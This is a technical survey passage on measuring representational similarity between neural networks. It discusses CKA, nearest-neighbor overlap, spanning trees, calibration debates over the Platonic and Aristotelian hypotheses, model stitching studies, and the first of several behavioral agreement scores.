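Two models that agree exactly on one row also agree on every row below it, but not necessarily on any row above. Shi and colleagues show how large the difference can be by scaling all representations to length 1 and replacing every dot product s with exp(β(s − 1)). Larger dot products stay larger, so the order of all distances and every neighbor list stay the same. But as β grows, the inputs become almost equally far apart, and CKA with the original falls toward √(D/(n − 1)), where D is the original's effective dimension and n is the number of inputs. With D = 20 and 1,024 inputs, that limit is 0.14, although mKNN is 1 at every k.

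The ranking no longer holds once a criterion tolerates some disagreement, as any practical test must. The cluster pair passes a test that requires a CKA of at least 0.99 but fails every nearest-neighbor test at k = 1. Unrelated models with very wide layers can do the same. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the tolerance, k, the number of inputs, the preprocessing, the choice of layers and any calibration as parts of the criterion. Under that definition, two papers that both report "mKNN" may be applying different tests.

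### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1,024 pictures and captions with 204 pairs of models, made up of 17 vision models and 12 language models. The models ranged in width from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number, so their chance levels on CKA differed greatly. For each pair, the researchers took the highest score over all layer pairs and calibrated it against shuffled inputs. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ranking by how well they predict text:

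| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Calibration weakened the trend for measures that use all distances and left it nearly unchanged for measures that use only neighbors. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which responds mainly to short distances, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they agree more on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

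The researchers found the same pattern with video. Calibrated CKA between video models and language models showed no trend with capability. mKNN rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest of the four video models. The researchers suggest that the smaller ones were too weak for any language model to match well.

Huh and colleagues can fairly reply that they based their case on mKNN, whose trend remained after calibration. The calibrated CKA scores also still rose somewhat with capability, with a correlation of 0.45.

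Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighborhoods. This is true of exact matches, as the ranking of criteria shows, but a higher CKA does not imply a higher mKNN. The cluster pair, for example, has a CKA of 0.999 but no nearest neighbors in common. Trends in CKA and mKNN therefore need separate evidence.

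### How calibrating a maximum can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum score over layers can remove the CKA trend. In each shuffle of the pairing, the layers with the largest effective dimension usually give the highest CKA, so they set the threshold. These may not be the layers that score highest with the correct pairing.

In BLOOMZ, a family of language models, the average highest CKA with the vision models rose from 0.336 for the smallest model (0.56 billion parameters) to 0.384 for the largest (7.1 billion). The threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, so subtracting it leaves 0.201 and 0.200 and removes the gain. But for all sizes except one, the threshold came from the first two layers of the language model, where effective dimension jumped from 134 to more than 240. The highest real scores mostly came from the last tenth of the model's layers. Subtracting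 the threshold of the layer pair with the highest score restored most of the upward trend.

The number of layer pairs made almost no difference, although Gröger and colleagues had blamed it for much of the inflation in deeper models. In the 136 model pairs that Shi and colleagues tested first, the maximum score across layer pairs after shuffling averaged only 0.00006 above the chance level of the single highest layer pair.

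They compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models. The numbers below are rank correlations between the score and language model size, averaged over the vision models. A value of 1 means the score rose with every increase in size for every vision model, and −1 means it always fell.

| Language models | CKA, best layer pair, raw | CKA, best layer pair, calibrated | CKA, middle layers, calibrated | CKA, last layers, calibrated | Debiased CKA, best layer pair | mKNN, best layer pair, calibrated |
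|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 5 sizes | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-1, 3 sizes | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 sizes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Pythia, 7 sizes | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In LLaMA-1, calibration changed the trend from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). Between the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the highest score rose by 0.014 but the threshold rose by 0.033, so the larger models scored lower after calibration. In Pythia, the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold, so the trend still rose after calibration.

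Gröger and colleagues can reply with the LLaMA-1 results. In those models, the layers with the highest chance level lay in the same part of the network as the layers with the highest scores, so the threshold was based on roughly the right layers. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. Debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero, gave −0.38 without calibration. By these tests, the best-matching layers of the larger LLaMA-1 models are not more similar to vision models than those of the smaller ones.

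The result is the opposite at the middle and last layers of the same models, with calibrated trends of 0.97 and 1.00. With the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, calibrated CKA at these two fixed depths rises with size in all four families. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call global convergence an open question. Each family has three sizes, so a perfect rise would occur by chance one time in six. Bigger models in these families also tend to be deeper and wider, which makes it hard to tell what causes a trend.

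### What larger probe sets reveal

mKNN has a problem of its own. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points but searched for their neighbors in larger collections, with up to 1 million pairs from WIT and 15 million from the web dataset LAION. At k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the largest collection. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. It stayed stable when k was 1% of the collection, which means 150,000 neighbors out of 15 million.

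A bigger collection contains closer neighbors. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbor was 0.80 in the small set and 0.91 in the set of a million. For captions in OpenLLaMA-3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. In a small set, both models may pick the same picture of a car because the set contains no better match. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbors don't overlap even though both choices are reasonable.

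The paper concludes that vision and language models agree on broad categories almost as much as two models of the same kind do, but arrange the items within a category differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions closed the gap within categories. The original evidence for convergence was mainly that overlap rises with language ability. That rise was much weaker with a million pairs than with 1,024, and even with 1,024 it leveled off among recent models.

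This also matters for the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which may cover a whole category, so *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is the same coarse overlap that CKA measures.

Shi and colleagues explain the drop by counting the neighbors that change between models. For a given cutoff distance in model B, some of an input's k nearest neighbors in model A lie beyond the cutoff, and some other inputs lie within it. At one cutoff, the two groups have the same expected size, κ. For independently drawn inputs, the average number of neighbors that change differs from κ by at most √(κ/2). If κ is 80 at k = 100, between about 74 and 86 neighbors change on average, and the overlap is between about 0.14 and 0.26.

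As n grows with k fixed, the boundary moves inward, and κ depends on how well the models agree about ever shorter distances. If k grows in proportion to n, the boundary stays where it is. Overlap should therefore depend mainly on k/n, the share of inputs that each list covers. In tests on between 256 and 16,384 images from COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the overlap for k = 100 was within 4% of the overlap for k = 10 at the same k/n. For k = 1, it differed by up to 19%, so the rule is less accurate for very short lists.

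The same experiment measured how much overlap each kind of pair lost when the number of images doubled and k stayed at 10:

| Pair of models | Typical loss per doubling |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different random seeds | 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated models | 50% |

Between a vision model and a language model, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 over the whole range. The change in scale therefore explains why Huh and colleagues and *Back into Plato's Cave* report such different scores. The drop is not an artifact of this change, because models that agreed at short distances would keep their overlap, as the models with different seeds did. The conclusion that vision and language models share mostly coarse structure therefore still holds.

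Shi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap at fixed k has three possible limits as n grows. It approaches 1 if the models differ around each input only by a local change of scale. It approaches a value between 0 and 1 if one model also stretches some directions more than others. It approaches 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. The results for vision and language models fit the last case, but they cover sizes only up to 16,384, so they can't establish the limit. The account correctly predicts that the overlap falls for these models, but a predictor built from the crossing count underestimated how quickly.

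Defenders of convergence can answer that overlap depends heavily on the choice of layer. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, using the vision models' last layers instead of their middle layers raised the median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144. But the overlap still fell by about 25% each time the number of inputs doubled.

### Shared spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises another objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis, which attributes the different results from mKNN and CKA to local versus global structure. mKNN compares the identities of close neighbors, while CKA compares distances across the whole set. The measures therefore also differ in whether they compare identities or distances, which could equally explain the results.

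Separating the two requires a measure that covers the whole set and ignores the size of distances. The paper compares the two models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. To build each tree, a computer adds links from shortest to longest, skipping any between inputs that are already connected. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the stretch pair, both trees link each input to the next, so the score is 1. In the cluster pair, the trees share two of their five links, so the score is 0.4.

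After calibration over layer pairs, tree overlap between vision and language models rose with capability, as mKNN did. The paper also weighted shared tree links and shared neighbors by how closely the models agreed on the distances between the linked or neighboring inputs. As the required agreement became stricter, both scores fell and their trends flattened. The same happened with a distance measure that accounts for the local shape of the data, and with videos instead of pictures. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart they are.

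The strictest setting is weak evidence by itself. At that setting, a link whose length differs by 0.01% between the models loses about 63% of its weight, so scores are close to zero for every pair and cannot show a trend. The looser settings, where the trend weakens gradually, are better evidence.

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is a global measure. The tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbor, because that is the input's shortest link. These links always make up at least half of the tree. In this study, they made up about 85% of the language models' trees and about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap was also only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as mKNN at k = 1. A rise in one measure will therefore usually appear in the other.

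The remaining links, which connect groups of nearest neighbors, are the real test of global structure. Vision and language models shared more of these links than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in every pair at the last layers. The typical overlap was 0.016 at the middle layers and 0.035 at the last, compared with 0.001 by chance. It is unclear whether the overlap rises with model size. Across the five BLOOMZ models, the trend was −0.16 at the middle layers and 0.57 at the last, and the latter was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

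There is therefore still a case for tree overlap. A test on five model sizes can easily miss a real trend, and on a smaller set of 1,024 inputs the last-layer trend was 0.72, which would have been significant without the correction. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that part of their rule for calling tree overlap "mostly nearest neighbors" was almost certain to be met, because about 85% of the links in a random selection from these trees would have been nearest-neighbor links.

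Neighbor lists and spanning trees can also disagree, even when the models are close to each other. For example, two models might place four points at the corners of a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high, except that one bottom corner is 0.1 too far out in the first model and 0.1 too far in in the second. The spanning tree includes the shorter of the two long sides, which is the top side in the first model and the bottom side in the second. Each point's neighbors are in the same order in both models, so mKNN is 1 at every k. Conversely, the stretch pair has identical trees but an mKNN of 0.9 at k = 2. Matching spanning trees is therefore neither a stronger nor a weaker criterion than matching neighbor lists, and both are weaker than matching the order of all distances.

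### Which conflicts remain

Two of the conflicts now have good explanations. Huh and colleagues and *Back into Plato's Cave* used the same measure on the same kind of data but at different values of k/n, so both sets of scores can be right. The Aristotelian hypothesis and the finding of shared spanning trees conflict less than they seem, because most of the links shared by the models' trees join nearest neighbors.

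The disagreement over CKA is only partly explained. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 187 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation with capability from 0.50 to 0.40 for CKA and left it at 0.51 for mKNN. The drop was 0.10 larger for CKA than for mKNN, compared with 0.40 larger in the original study, and the 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two studies used nearly the same models, except that the repetition lacked the largest LLaMA-1 model (65 billion parameters). The results for debiased CKA are even harder to reconcile, and nobody has yet explained the difference. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration cut its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, while the repetition found 0.37 before and 0.36 after. Calibration should change debiased CKA little, since it is already zero on average for shuffled inputs.

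Preprocessing affects the trends of both measures. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before scaling each representation to length 1, and later studies of the trend mostly did the same. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the representations at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the trend with size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. A few units with extreme values, which are common in language models, can determine whether similarity appears to rise or fall. The mKNN trend survives calibration, but this does not rule out the effect of extreme values, because shuffling the inputs leaves each model's own activations unchanged.

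Vision and language models differ mostly in which pairs of inputs they place closer together, and no rescaling can remove that disagreement. This makes them unlike the stretch pair, which has similar neighbors and distances that one model stretches unevenly. Shi and colleagues tested for a similar stretch by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. A common scale factor and an added constant explained most of the difference. Allowing any further stretch that kept the distances in order changed the amount explained by only about 0.1%. About a tenth of the difference remained even after they fitted a separate stretch for each input.

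In a simplified mathematical setting, two learners that train on the same kind of data with different objectives provably agree on the order of all distances but disagree on their size. Real image networks trained with the same two objectives behaved differently. At k = 10, the nearest-neighbor overlap was 0.64 to 0.72 between networks that shared an objective and 0.31 between networks that didn't, so the objectives changed the neighbors as well as the distances.

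A cleaner test of convergence would change capability while keeping depth and width fixed. Shi and colleagues propose using existing models that learn to match images with text. Researchers have trained versions of these models with the same architecture on anywhere from 80 million to 2 billion examples. Shi and colleagues also recommend measuring the trend at several values of k/n, since more capable models could agree more about broad categories without agreeing more about individual neighbors.

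## Model stitching

CKA, nearest-neighbor lists and spanning trees each record a different relation among the inputs, but none of them tests which relations matter to a network's output. Model stitching does, by feeding one model's activations into another model and checking how well the second still performs. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the technique for image networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed it into a general measure in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. The procedure has five steps:

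1. Freeze both trained models, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut each model at a layer. Keep the layers up to the cut from one model (the sender) and the layers after the cut from the other (the receiver).
3. Join the two parts with a small new layer that turns the sender's activations into a list of the width the receiver needs.
4. Train only this connecting layer, usually on the receiver's task.
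5. Measure the stitched model's error on test data and subtract the receiver's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

In symbols, with A as the sender, B as the receiver and L as the error:

penalty = minimum over s of L(B after the cut ∘ s ∘ A up to the cut) − L(B)

The symbol ∘ means that the part on its left takes the output of the part on its right as input, and s is any permitted connecting layer. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.9.

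Take models A and B from the cat, dog and truck example, where B's points are A's points rotated by about 53 degrees. Suppose the rest of B labels an input a vehicle if unit 1 is below −4, and an animal otherwise. On its own, B gets all three inputs right. With A as the sender, the result depends on the connecting layer:

| Connecting layer | Unit 1 for cat | Unit 1 for dog | Unit 1 for truck | Correct answers |
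|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Swap the two units | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Rotate by 53 degrees | 3 | −1 | −8 | 3 of 3 |

The penalty is 33 points if the connecting layer may only reorder units, and 0 if it may rotate.

### Why the connecting layer must be simple

A large connecting network could learn the task by itself, so the stitched model would do well with almost any sender. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by using untrained networks with random weights as senders. With their simple connecting layers, the penalty was high, especially for cuts at later layers. When they instead retrained all of the receiver's later layers, trained and untrained senders could give similar results.

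The set of permitted maps does the same work in stitching that invariances do in other measures. If the connecting layer can be any rotation, for example, rotating the sender's activations cannot change the penalty. Each set carries an assumption about how the two models correspond:

| Permitted maps | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Permutations | Each of the receiver's units has one counterpart among the sender's units |
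| Rotations and reflections | The two layers have the same distances between inputs and differ only in their axes |
| Affine maps | Each value the receiver needs is a weighted sum of the sender's units, plus a constant |
| Small nonlinear networks | The sender's activations contain the needed information in a form that a small network can extract |

Permutations are too strict for most pairs, since few neurons have a counterpart in another model. Most studies use affine maps. In image networks, the same map usually applies at every position, so it can recombine units but cannot move information between positions. In language models, the same map applies to every token.

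Even an affine map can match dissimilar representations when there are few inputs. Model C had a CKA of only 0.05 with model A, but its representations of the three inputs are an exact affine map of A's. Researchers therefore train the connecting layer on many more inputs and measure the penalty on held-out inputs.

### Why the direction matters

Suppose a model D represents cat and dog as 1 and truck as 0. Model A can be stitched to D without any loss, because an affine map can merge A's separate representations of cat and dog. But D cannot be stitched to a model that has to tell cats from dogs, because no connecting layer can separate two identical representations.

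In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that, with an ideal receiver and no limit on the connecting layer, stitching works perfectly if and only if the sender's representation contains all the task information that the receiver's does. A successful stitch in one direction therefore doesn't show that the receiver's representation contains all the task information in the sender's. They recommend stitching in both directions, dividing each stitched model's accuracy by its receiver's, and reporting the lower ratio. They also prove that two representations with the same information about a detailed task have the same information about any coarser version of it. The reverse does not hold, so a stitch that works for "animal or vehicle" may fail for "cat or dog".

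Stitching two language models can work much better in one direction than the other. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from one model's final layer to another's output head, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. They tested the combinations on 100 multiple-choice exam questions. Alone, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got 42% right and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 58%. The larger model's activations still gave 58% when passed through the smaller model's head, 16 points above the smaller model alone. The smaller model's activations gave only 36% through the larger model's head, 22 points below the larger model alone.

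### Which networks Bansal and colleagues could stitch

Bansal and colleagues set out to test two opposite possibilities. Either each training run produces its own incompatible internals, or all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. They stitched image networks at matching depths and varied one aspect of training at a time:

| Difference between sender and receiver | Networks | Result |
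|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Six architectures, trained on CIFAR-10 | Penalty of at most about 3 points at every layer |
| Objective: learning without labels or with them | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Penalty of at most about 5 points at every layer |
| Labels: only "animal" or "object", or 10% or 50% random | ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | First half of the sender's layers about as good as the receiver's |
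| Data: 25,000 images or 10,000 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Stitched model better than the receiver |
| Data: 5,000 images or 10,000 | Trained on CIFAR-10 | First few layers about as good, middle layers much worse |
| Width: double or normal | ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | Wide sender improves a narrow receiver, but not the reverse |

A similar result held for networks that differed in seed and shared no training images. Longer training also produced better senders, and networks trained for 160 epochs remained compatible with ones trained for 80. The only senders whose early layers performed worse were those trained on completely random labels.

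The results with less data suggested that early layers could be trained on few examples. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, freezing them, and training the rest on the full set. The resulting network's accuracy came within 2 points of the original's.

CKA gave less consistent results on the same kinds of networks. On CIFAR-10, CKA scores between a network trained without labels and one trained with them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Between networks that differed only in seed, CKA could be as low as 0. Bansal and colleagues argue that CKA counts every feature, including useless ones, while a connecting layer can discard features the receiving network doesn't use. They conclude that good networks learn similar representations. The evidence comes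 only from image models and, apart from the controls, from cuts at the same depth in both networks.

### Stitches that work despite a low CKA

Davari and colleagues showed experimentally that a network can keep its accuracy while its CKA scores change. This can also happen in stitched networks. In the three-input example, the rest of B uses only unit 1. If B is stitched to itself with a connecting layer that multiplies unit 2 by ten, every output stays the same, but the CKA between the original and altered activations is 0.46.

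In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched a trained image network to itself with a connecting layer that initially changed nothing. They then trained the layer to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. It took deliberate training to get CKA this low, as ordinary stitches between networks from different seeds averaged 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another.

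Stitching performance and CKA can also move in opposite directions even when training does not penalize CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues initialized a connecting layer with the map that best reproduced the receiver's activations, then trained it on the task. The stitched model improved while its CKA with the receiver's normal activations fell. When they limited the connecting layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions, layers trained on the task did better than layers that reproduced the highest-variance directions, which dominate CKA.

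*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by proving that kernel alignment, which is CKA without the centering step, can bound the error after stitching. This upper bound is consistent with the experiments because it limits the error when alignment is high but allows a small error when alignment is low.

### When a good stitch connects unlike models

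The main objection to stitching is that a low penalty may show only that the connecting layer extracted some signal the receiving model could use. The two models could still represent their inputs very differently.

In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues trained 16 small image networks, each with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they connected every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. A layer worked well with nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. Even a layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another, though researchers usually think of early layers as detecting simple patterns and late layers as sorting images into classes.

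This result may mean that late layers keep most of the detail in the image, or that the connecting layer produces unnatural activations that still lead the receiver to the right class. To test the second explanation, the researchers measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's normal ones. This distance was usually larger than for a connecting layer trained to reproduce the normal activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

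In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested the objection with models whose differences they controlled. They used images of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. One model learned to classify by digit while the background color varied at random, and another learned to classify by color while the digit varied. They then stitched the color model into the digit model, using images in which each digit always had its own color. At all five cuts, the stitched model was more accurate than the digit model alone. By the usual criterion, the two models are similar, even though one uses color and the other uses shape.

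In this test, some information about shape might still have passed through the color model. Smith and colleagues therefore stitched a model that had only received plain colored squares into one trained on gray digits, and used colored squares as the inputs. Accuracy was 100% at every cut, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. Stitching also worked when they removed the sender and replaced its activations with random numbers grouped around one random center per class.

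The researchers repeated these tests with larger networks. One receiver was an ImageNet classifier, and another could identify ten bird species from pictures of their songs' sound frequencies:

| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet model | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
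| ImageNet model (ten classes) into birdsong model | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. When they spread the noise more widely around each center, accuracy fell. Clusters are enough for the same reason that model C is an affine map of model A. Ten tight clusters act like ten inputs, so if the layer has at least nine units, the connecting layer can usually map each cluster to where the receiver represents the desired class, whatever the clusters originally meant. Testing with an untrained sender doesn't reveal this problem, because its activations don't form one tight cluster per class.

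The results weaken the claim that an accuracy gain from stitching shows the sender is better than the receiver. Smith and colleagues found gains when they stitched the color model into the digit model, and at some layers in the opposite direction, but the two models can't each be better than the other. Stitching a model to itself also raised accuracy, so the connecting layer itself contributes to the gains. That effect doesn't explain all of Bansal and colleagues' results, though, because an extra layer should help in both directions, and their narrow senders did not improve wide receivers.

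Defenders of model stitching can point out that the noise and birdsong tests, unlike the original method, used a different task from the one the receiver had learned. The color and digit test is harder to dismiss because it followed the original method, and both models were over 98% accurate on the images used for the stitch.

### Training on the task or matching activations

Most of these results use *task-loss matching*, which trains the connecting layer to make the stitched model's answers correct. The alternative, *direct matching*, trains the layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the cut. Direct matching doesn't need labels, and for an affine map it has an exact least-squares solution.

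In the three-input example, direct matching from A to B finds the 53-degree rotation. Task-loss matching could find a very different map, such as one that sets unit 1 to 4x − 10, where x is A's first unit, and unit 2 to 0. Unit 1 would then be 10 for cat, 10 for dog and −10 for truck. All three answers would be right, but cat and dog would have the same representation, and B never produces these activations on its own.

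Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on three architectures, using networks that differed only in their starting weights. Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy on one architecture and never fell below about 80% of the receiver's accuracy on any of them. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task-loss matching gets its higher accuracy in the wrong way. They trained ten networks of each of two types on CIFAR-10 and repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA. They added an easier test, which asks whether a layer is most similar to itself among all the layers of its own network. The table gives the share of layers that each method identified correctly:

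| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, vision Transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

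Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The connecting layers were initialized with the direct-matching solution, which passes this test, so training on the task caused the failure.

To see what training had changed, Balogh and Jelasity built detectors that separate a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors usually distinguished task-trained activations from the receiver's normal ones, often perfectly. Activations from direct matching looked normal whenever the stitched model was accurate. This supports the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm.

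Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether each method's scores tracked how useful different layers were to a simple classifier. Across three datasets, the rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.98 for the accuracy of direct matching and 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA. They recommend direct matching for measuring similarity, and task-loss matching for evidence that two models are not similar. If the stitch fails even when the connecting layer is allowed to produce any activations, the models probably have little in common.

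Failure is also weak evidence, because training may miss a good connecting layer. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched the large vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP2 and tested them on a classification task. When they cut both models after layer 2 of 24 and used DINOv2 as the sender, task-loss matching gave 25.1% accuracy and direct matching gave 49.4%. They then trained the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's final features, instead of its activations at the cut, before training it on the task. This raised accuracy to 51.7% with the same models, cut and kind of connecting layer, so the 25.1% was mostly due to poor training.

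Direct matching may also fail because small errors at the cut grow as they pass through the receiver's remaining layers. Mai and colleagues found large differences in final features even when the match at the cut was close. Gorbett and Jana used direct matching to stitch together two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. With the cut a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, the stitched models got 0% of the exam questions right. At the last layer they got 70% with Qwen as the sender and 58% with Llama, the same as each sender alone. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models are compatible only near the output, but growing errors could produce the same pattern. Nobody has yet tried training the middle-layer connections on the receiver's final features.

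### Adding the inputs that a model cannot distinguish

A model that classifies by color gives nearly the same representation to a red 3 and a red 7, while a model that classifies by digit does not. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) use such differences to answer Smith and colleagues. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the real image. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target. They then test the stitched model on ordinary images.

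If the receiver also responds to each artificial image much as it does to the real one, the connecting layer learns a mapping that works on ordinary images. Otherwise, the targets are wrong for ordinary images and the stitch fails. Correct labels can't serve as targets here because each artificial image has the same label as its original and almost the same activations in the sender, so the connecting layer would learn what it learns in ordinary stitching.

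The researchers stitched four senders into a CIFAR-10 classifier, which served as the receiver. The senders were the classifier itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network that had learned to rely on a colored pixel that revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four scored as highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers. With the artificial images, similarity fell faster for each successive sender, and for the network that relied on the colored pixel it soon dropped to chance. The new method also removed most of the connecting layer's ability to exploit pixel clues that were absent from both models' training data.

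Earlier work had found that ordinary networks were similar to networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. A newer method showed clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of resistant networks were the most alike.

The case for invariance-aware stitching rests partly on intuition because there is no true similarity score to check it against, as Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested it only on image classifiers. The method's artificial images are unlike any the models receive in use. Two networks could give the same answers for every real photograph and still score low because they respond differently to images generated from noise.

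### CKA and stitching on the same networks

In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) computed both measures for two networks that identify jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. The networks have the same architecture and nearly the same number of weights, but different inputs. One, ParT, receives every particle in the jet. The other receives a summary that follows only the main branch as the jet splits, and the researchers knew beforehand that this summary leaves out useful information.

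They measured performance as background rejection. At a setting that keeps half of the real top-quark jets, a rejection of 291 means that one in 291 other jets gets through. ParT scored 291 by itself and the summary network 136. The researchers then used the summary network as the sender and ParT as the receiver, and repeated the experiment with a sender that received the full record of the jet's splitting:

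| Sender's input | Cut after layer | CKA with ParT | Background rejection after stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 | 0.76 | 128 |
| Summary | 5 | 0.93 | 136 |
| Full record | 1 | 0.75 | 134 |
| Full record | 5 | 0.96 | 242 |

With the summary as input, CKA rose steeply with depth, but the stitched model hardly improved. Rai and Ganguly conclude that geometric similarity and interchangeability are different properties. The small improvement is partly a ceiling effect, because 128 was already close to the 136 that the sender reached by itself. The comparison at layer 5 is more convincing, because the two senders' CKA scores differed by only 0.03 while their rejection differed by a factor of 1.8.

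With ParT as the sender and the summary network as the receiver, stitching and CKA rose together. The stitched model kept 20% of ParT's rejection at layer 1 and 91% at layer 5. But ParT stitched to itself rose almost as much, from 29% to 93%. Most of the increase therefore came from the design of the connection, which compresses the whole jet into a single list of 128 numbers, so it is not strong evidence that the two measures agree.

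The result also depended on the performance measure. Rai and Ganguly also computed the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random top-quark jet higher than a random background jet. The summary network stitched into ParT kept about 99% of ParT's AUC at every depth, although it let through more than twice as many background jets.

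## Agreement on answers and on errors

Unlike stitching, behavioral measures use only the models' answers, and most count how often those answers match. They differ in which matches they count and how many they attribute to chance, so they can give the same pair of models very different scores.

Take an invented test of 100 questions with four options each. Models A and B both get 90 right, and their answers compare as follows:

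| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 85 |
| Only A wrong | 5 |
| Only B wrong | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 |

### Six scores from one answer sheet

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (85 + 4) / 100 | 0.89 |
| Error consistency | (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) | 0.44 |
| Wrong-answer agreement | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| CAPA, hard answers | (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) | 0.41 |
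| Shared wrong answers among missed questions | 4 / 15 | 0.27 |
| The same, corrected for chance | (0.267 − 0.018) / (1 − 0.018) | 0.25 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. It needs no answer key, but it mostly reflects accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would, on average, both be right on 81 of every 100 questions and agree on about 81.3, including matching wrong answers.

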